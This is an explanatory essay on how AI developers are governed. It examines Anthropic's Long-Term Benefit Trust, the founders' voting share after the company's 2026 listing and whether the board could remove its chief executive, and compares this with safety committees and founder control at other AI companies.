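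OpenAI scored 35% on governance, behind Anthropic (49%) and the Emirati company G42 (38%). The median across the twelve companies was 20%. Ten of the twelve scored at least half marks for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, but the companies did much worse on checking those decisions. Only G42 had a formal risk committee at management level. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who had the final say or a veto over major steps such as pausing development.

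These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company could score well and still ignore its framework, and a careful company could score badly because it wrote too little. OpenAI's score is based on a framework that predates its agreement with California, so the score probably understates the SSC's formal power.

Nvidia scored highest on emergency procedures, at 75%, because it commits to regular safety drills. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could run a similar drill by ordering a halt to a model shortly before launch, without telling the launch team it was a drill. An outside observer could record who received the order, who tried to get around it and how long it took to take effect. The drill would take a few days and would show whether people obey the committee when they don't want to.

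## Anthropic's trust and founder control of votes

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, and those directors can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the trust cannot halt a release. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of its first trustees. At several rivals, a founder holds enough votes to choose the directors. Anthropic has combined the two arrangements since it listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. The trust elects most of the board, and the founders hold a majority of the votes on nearly everything else.

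### Why Anthropic set up a trust

Normally only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, argues that this pushes directors towards profit even in a public benefit corporation, because the law lets them consider the public's interests but doesn't make them answer to the public. Anthropic expected AI to affect many people who would never own its shares or buy its products, so it created a special Class T stock and gave it to trustees with no financial stake in the company.

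The LTBT is a purpose trust, which means that the trustees must pursue a stated purpose and have no particular beneficiaries. Its purpose, like Anthropic's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit while balancing the interests of stockholders and of the people the company affects. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce the trust agreement in court, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. So if the trustees neglected humanity's interests, the agreement would leave it to the company they supervise, or its investors, to go to court.

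Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with rare, extreme questions, such as whether the company's leaders had good reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks and not simply to launch first. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus for the 2026 listing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management.

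### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Besides Christiano, they were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Shah, the chair, is the only one of the five who is still a trustee.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other trustees as of late October. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat was empty. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom the trust had appointed earlier, was no longer a trustee.

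Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and appoint their own successors by majority vote. Before appointing one, they must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Its members include Daniela Amodei, a founder and the president of Anthropic and Dario Amodei's sister, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill such a committee, but she can serve because it exempts "controlled companies", and the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic one.

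The 2023 terms also required the trustees to consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. The directors and chief executive could not veto a choice, and people who work closely with a company will sometimes know a good candidate. But being consulted gives Dario Amodei, the chief executive, a chance to influence the choice of people who might one day help to remove him.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees' backgrounds support this view, although Fontaine and Stubbs know a lot about national security. None of them has Christiano's experience of trying to keep AI under human control. This may matter less because the trustees choose directors and do not evaluate models, but they would still need to recognise when a director was accepting a weak technical argument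 from management.

### What the trustees can do and find out

In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and was to gain the power to elect three as time passed or the company raised money. The board has since grown to seven. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026. Filling one of those four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three on its own.

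The trust has been slow to use its rights. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out which directors held which seats on 7 October:

- stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi
- the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan
- the trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

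Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined only in April. If loops lists the seats correctly, directors elected by the trust held a majority for about a month before Kreps left, and had not regained it by early October. In the meantime the board could split three to three, and Dario Amodei had the tie-breaking vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

Hastings, the lead independent director, co-founded Netflix, where shareholders kept re-electing him while the company disregarded their votes on governance. He presumably understands better than most directors how a founder can ignore the people who are supposed to restrain him.

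Under their 2023 agreement with Anthropic, the trustees can ask for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or because answering would take effort clearly out of proportion to the answer's value. The company must also warn the trustees before certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Neither example covers an ordinary release.

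For anything else, the trustees have to know what to ask. OpenAI's directors had the same difficulty in 2023, and trustees are a step further from the company than directors. Their best remedy is probably to talk to the directors they elected. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, so they should hear about a dangerous model before the trustees do.

It is less clear that the directors would get to decide what happened to such a model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on a risky release. The directors could still order a halt because they supervise the company, but OpenAI's committee has written authority to do so.

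### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares, offered at $83 each, began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering and a private sale to seven technology companies raised about $107 billion before the underwriters bought extra shares, but gave investors very little control.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of its prospectus, describes five kinds of common stock:

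| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders, other holders | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
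| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes its own directors, a majority of the board | No |

The general vote fills the three board seats that the trust does not, so the founders can now choose those three directors. Ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", according to the filing. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the sale, but their Class N shares carry no general vote.

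The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the company wanted to help insulate them from outside shareholders. Lichtenberg puts each founder's ordinary shares at about 240 million, which gives the seven founders together roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. If they do, they will own about 2% and still cast 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic sells.

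The seven founders who control the Class F share are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Chris Olah and Sam McCandlish. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a co-founder, has no say in the share. A majority of the seven decides how to vote it. If they can't agree, its votes follow those of the Class A shares, so the other shareholders would decide. Even then, Dario Amodei would have some extra influence because he also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

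The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust should become the most powerful party in the company after the founders leave. At that point the board will also divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for investors to replace the directors quickly. But the founders can name successors in a confidential, ranked list, so shareholders can't know who might one day help control the company.

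### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and gave stockholders a way out of it. Morley and colleagues describe three routes for changing its powers in any important way:

1. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on the change.
2. The trustees and the directors could agree on it, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
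3. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could make the change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe", and the required supermajority was to grow as the trust gained power. A failsafe makes sense in case trustees turn out to be foolish or corrupt, but the investors could also have used it against trustees who were doing their job well and costing them money. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, raised this objection and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details and for never showing that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

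By October 2026, loops could find nothing in Anthropic's corporate charter that let stockholders override the trust. Stockholders needed the trust's consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. If that failsafe still existed, it was presumably in the secret trust agreement. A separate voting agreement was also secret, and loops thought it might require the trust to elect directors in certain ways.

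Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. That is very different from giving investors that power. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) had reported a Harvard Law critique that made the claim in the article's headline. The founders' share of the vote answers much of that critique, because outside shareholders together hold less than half the general vote and can't win one without the founders.

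But if Mowshowitz is right, the executives the trust is supposed to hold to account are among those who can overrule it, with the support of their staff. Such an arrangement protects the mission well against investors but poorly against a chief executive whom most of the staff admire.

### Could the directors dismiss Dario Amodei?

Suppose the directors elected by the trust decide, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, that they can no longer believe what the chief executive tells them. They need a majority of the board. If the three directors elected by stockholders all oppose the dismissal, the result depends on whether the trust has filled its seats and whether Amodei votes on his own job:

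| Situation | For dismissal | Against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full board, trust's directors united | 4 | 3 | Dismissed |
| One trust seat vacant, Amodei votes | 3 | 3 | He stays |
| One trust seat vacant, Amodei does not vote | 3 | 2 | Dismissed |
| Full board, one trust director sides with Amodei, who does not vote | 3 | 3 | He stays |

Amodei can therefore keep his job because of a vacancy, even though his conflict of interest should prevent him from using a casting vote. If the directors refused to act, the trustees could replace them with people who would. Three of the four current trustees could do this, assuming they remove directors by majority vote, as they do when appointing new trustees.

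Amodei would lose his job but not his seat on the board. OpenAI's directors could remove colleagues from the board in 2023, but Anthropic's founders control Amodei's seat. He could still attend meetings, ask to see the company's records and argue for his return. The other directors could form a committee without him to handle the dispute, as Market Basket's directors did with a director they didn't trust.

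The founders could not use the general vote to remove the trust's directors, because normally only the trust can do so. They could vote down any proposal the board put to shareholders. They could also try to change or abolish the trust with the employees' help, or get the company or a group of long-standing stockholders to sue the trustees.

Amazon and Google would be in roughly the position Microsoft held in 2023, with no vote on the board but a great deal of money at stake. Before the listing, investors expected Anthropic to be worth about $1.5 trillion, which would make Google's stake worth about $200 billion. Both companies supply computing power to Anthropic, and Google had agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing after the share sale, subject to conditions. Zinner stresses that contractual rights like these are not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.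 Still, a board that had just fired the chief executive would want to know what each supplier planned to do.

Anthropic could hold out longer than OpenAI could have in 2023. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments were due in the year after September 2026. It also buys chips and computing capacity from several companies, which makes it harder for any one supplier to shut it down.

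### Would a staff revolt still work?

Most of the conditions that made the 2023 threat credible would exist at Anthropic. It is based in San Francisco, where non-compete contracts are void, and competitors would offer its researchers jobs. If Amodei's co-founders took his side, they could organise the staff. Google or Amazon could offer the whole group computing power. Both companies would probably prefer to see Amodei reinstated, since hiring the staff would wreck their investment, but Microsoft had much the same preference in 2023 and made the offer anyway.

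Anthropic's staff would have different financial incentives from OpenAI's, who were waiting for a tender offer that seemed likely to collapse without Altman. Anthropic's shares trade every day, so its employees can sell without a tender offer or Amodei's return, subject to any restrictions in the months after the listing. But a crisis would immediately lower the share price, and all employees could see the drop.

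Anthropic's employees also have a formal vote, which OpenAI's never had, though the prospectus limits it to certain matters. If those include the trust's powers, as Mowshowitz's reading implies, the founders and staff could vote to weaken the trust and then get directors who would bring Amodei back. They wouldn't have to rely on a threat to leave, and they might have a legal right to reverse the board's decision, which the people who did so at OpenAI in 2023 lacked.

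A staff revolt would in some ways be harder to win at Anthropic than at OpenAI. No one had authority over OpenAI's directors, so the dispute ended once they agreed to leave. If Anthropic's staff forced out four directors, the trustees could appoint four more who thought the same. The trustees hold no shares, don't work with the staff, and could take their time. But they also have other careers, and might not want to preside over the collapse of one of the world's most valuable companies.

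A revolt could still defeat a dismissal, and probably would if all the founders and most of the researchers wanted Amodei back. The directors would have a much better chance if some of the founders agreed with them. Four founders could cast the Class F vote against Amodei, and one of them could run the company. The directors would need to find out which founders agreed with them before they acted, and any founder they asked might tell Amodei.

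### How good a check is the trust?

Unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board they supervise. A trustee can therefore criticise the directors for being too soft on management without also criticising herself.

The trust could also have an effect without using its powers. Anthropic hoped that directors who owed their seats partly to the trustees would give more weight to the public. A director who expects to explain a decision to Bernanke or Shah may well ask harder questions first. This effect is difficult to observe from outside, because inaction by the trustees could mean that the directors are behaving well or that the trustees are not paying attention.

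Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for this is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Those doubts have weakened a little as trustees have left, because Anthropic's board formally chose only one of the current four. But a group that appoints its own members tends to pick people like those it already has, and the company still has a chance to comment on the choices. A stronger arrangement would let an outside body, such as a university or a scientific academy, nominate a trustee or two.

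The long vacancy on the board is harder to excuse, although the trust may have struggled to find a qualified director with no conflict of interest because Anthropic does business with so many companies. The trust left the seat empty from May until at least October, while the company prepared its most important governance change since 2023. During those months the trust's directors were not a majority. The public doesn't know how they voted on the founders' new share or whether the trustees objected to it.

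There is also no known case in which the trustees used their main power to remove a director or choose one whom management opposed. Rosenbacke and colleagues' warning about an unused stop authority applies here too, although nobody can test the removal of a chief executive in a drill. The trustees could still rehearse the earlier stages by asking for a sensitive safety record and timing the company's answer, or by agreeing on an interim chief executive in case they ever need one.

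### Founders' votes at other companies

Founders have at least as much protection at several of Anthropic's competitors, which have no trust between the founders and the board. The figures below come from different dates. Those for SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and Thinking Machines are from around 2025 and will have changed somewhat since.

| Company | Who has control | Basis | Could the directors dismiss the person in charge? |
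| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders and the trust | 50.1% of general votes for the founders; four of seven board seats for the trust | Yes, if the trust's four directors agree |
| SpaceX, which now owns xAI | Elon Musk | Roughly four-fifths of votes before the merger | On paper, but Musk could replace them |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% of votes | On paper, but Zuckerberg could replace them |
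| Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Slightly over half of votes together | Yes, if Page and Brin accept it |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | A board vote that reportedly outweighs all the other directors' | No, unless she agrees |

SpaceX issued new shares when it took over xAI in 2026, so Musk's exact percentage has changed. The merger also moved xAI into a much larger business that he already controlled. A director worried only about xAI's models would have to challenge him over the whole of SpaceX.

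Alphabet differs because its controlling founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, do not run it. Sundar Pichai is its chief executive, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and has much of a founder's standing with its researchers, but he sold the company in 2014, has no comparable voting power, and can be dismissed by his employer. Page and Brin can judge both men without defending their own jobs, so they are better placed than Zuckerberg or Musk to act as a check, if they choose to take an interest.

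Murati's reported voting rights are the most direct. She could outvote hostile directors at a board meeting, while Zuckerberg would have to elect a new board to get his way. Voting control protects a founder against directors and investors, but it can't keep employees who can get a better job. Murati's votes did not stop her co-founders from leaving in January 2026.

### The price of protection from investors

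The best reason to give founders control is that investors may punish a company for being careful. Suppose Anthropic wanted to delay a model for six months while a competitor released one. Its share price would probably fall, and shareholders with enough votes could ordinarily replace the directors who had agreed to the delay. The Class F share and the trust prevent them from doing so. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's duties as a PBC might lead some investors to discount the stock. Demand was still strong, and the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, above the offer price.

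Investors have accepted such terms from many technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that shareholders have had little financial reason to refuse such terms. It doesn't show that founder control improves performance, because the companies investors most want to own are the ones that can insist on it.

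The same votes protect founders from directors who have good reason to remove them. A founder can use the votes to finish a safety test over investors' objections or to skip one over directors' objections. Shareholders also have to trust that a founder who is careful now will be careful in ten years, when he may still control them.

Anthropic has tried to get the protection of founder control without all of its drawbacks by giving the founders power against investors and the trust power against the founders. This design is better than Meta's or SpaceX's if the trust keeps its seats filled and the founders and employees can't easily overrule it. If Meta's directors discovered that Zuckerberg had misled them about a dangerous model, they could vote to dismiss him, but he could replace them. They would probably do more good by resigning together and explaining why in public.
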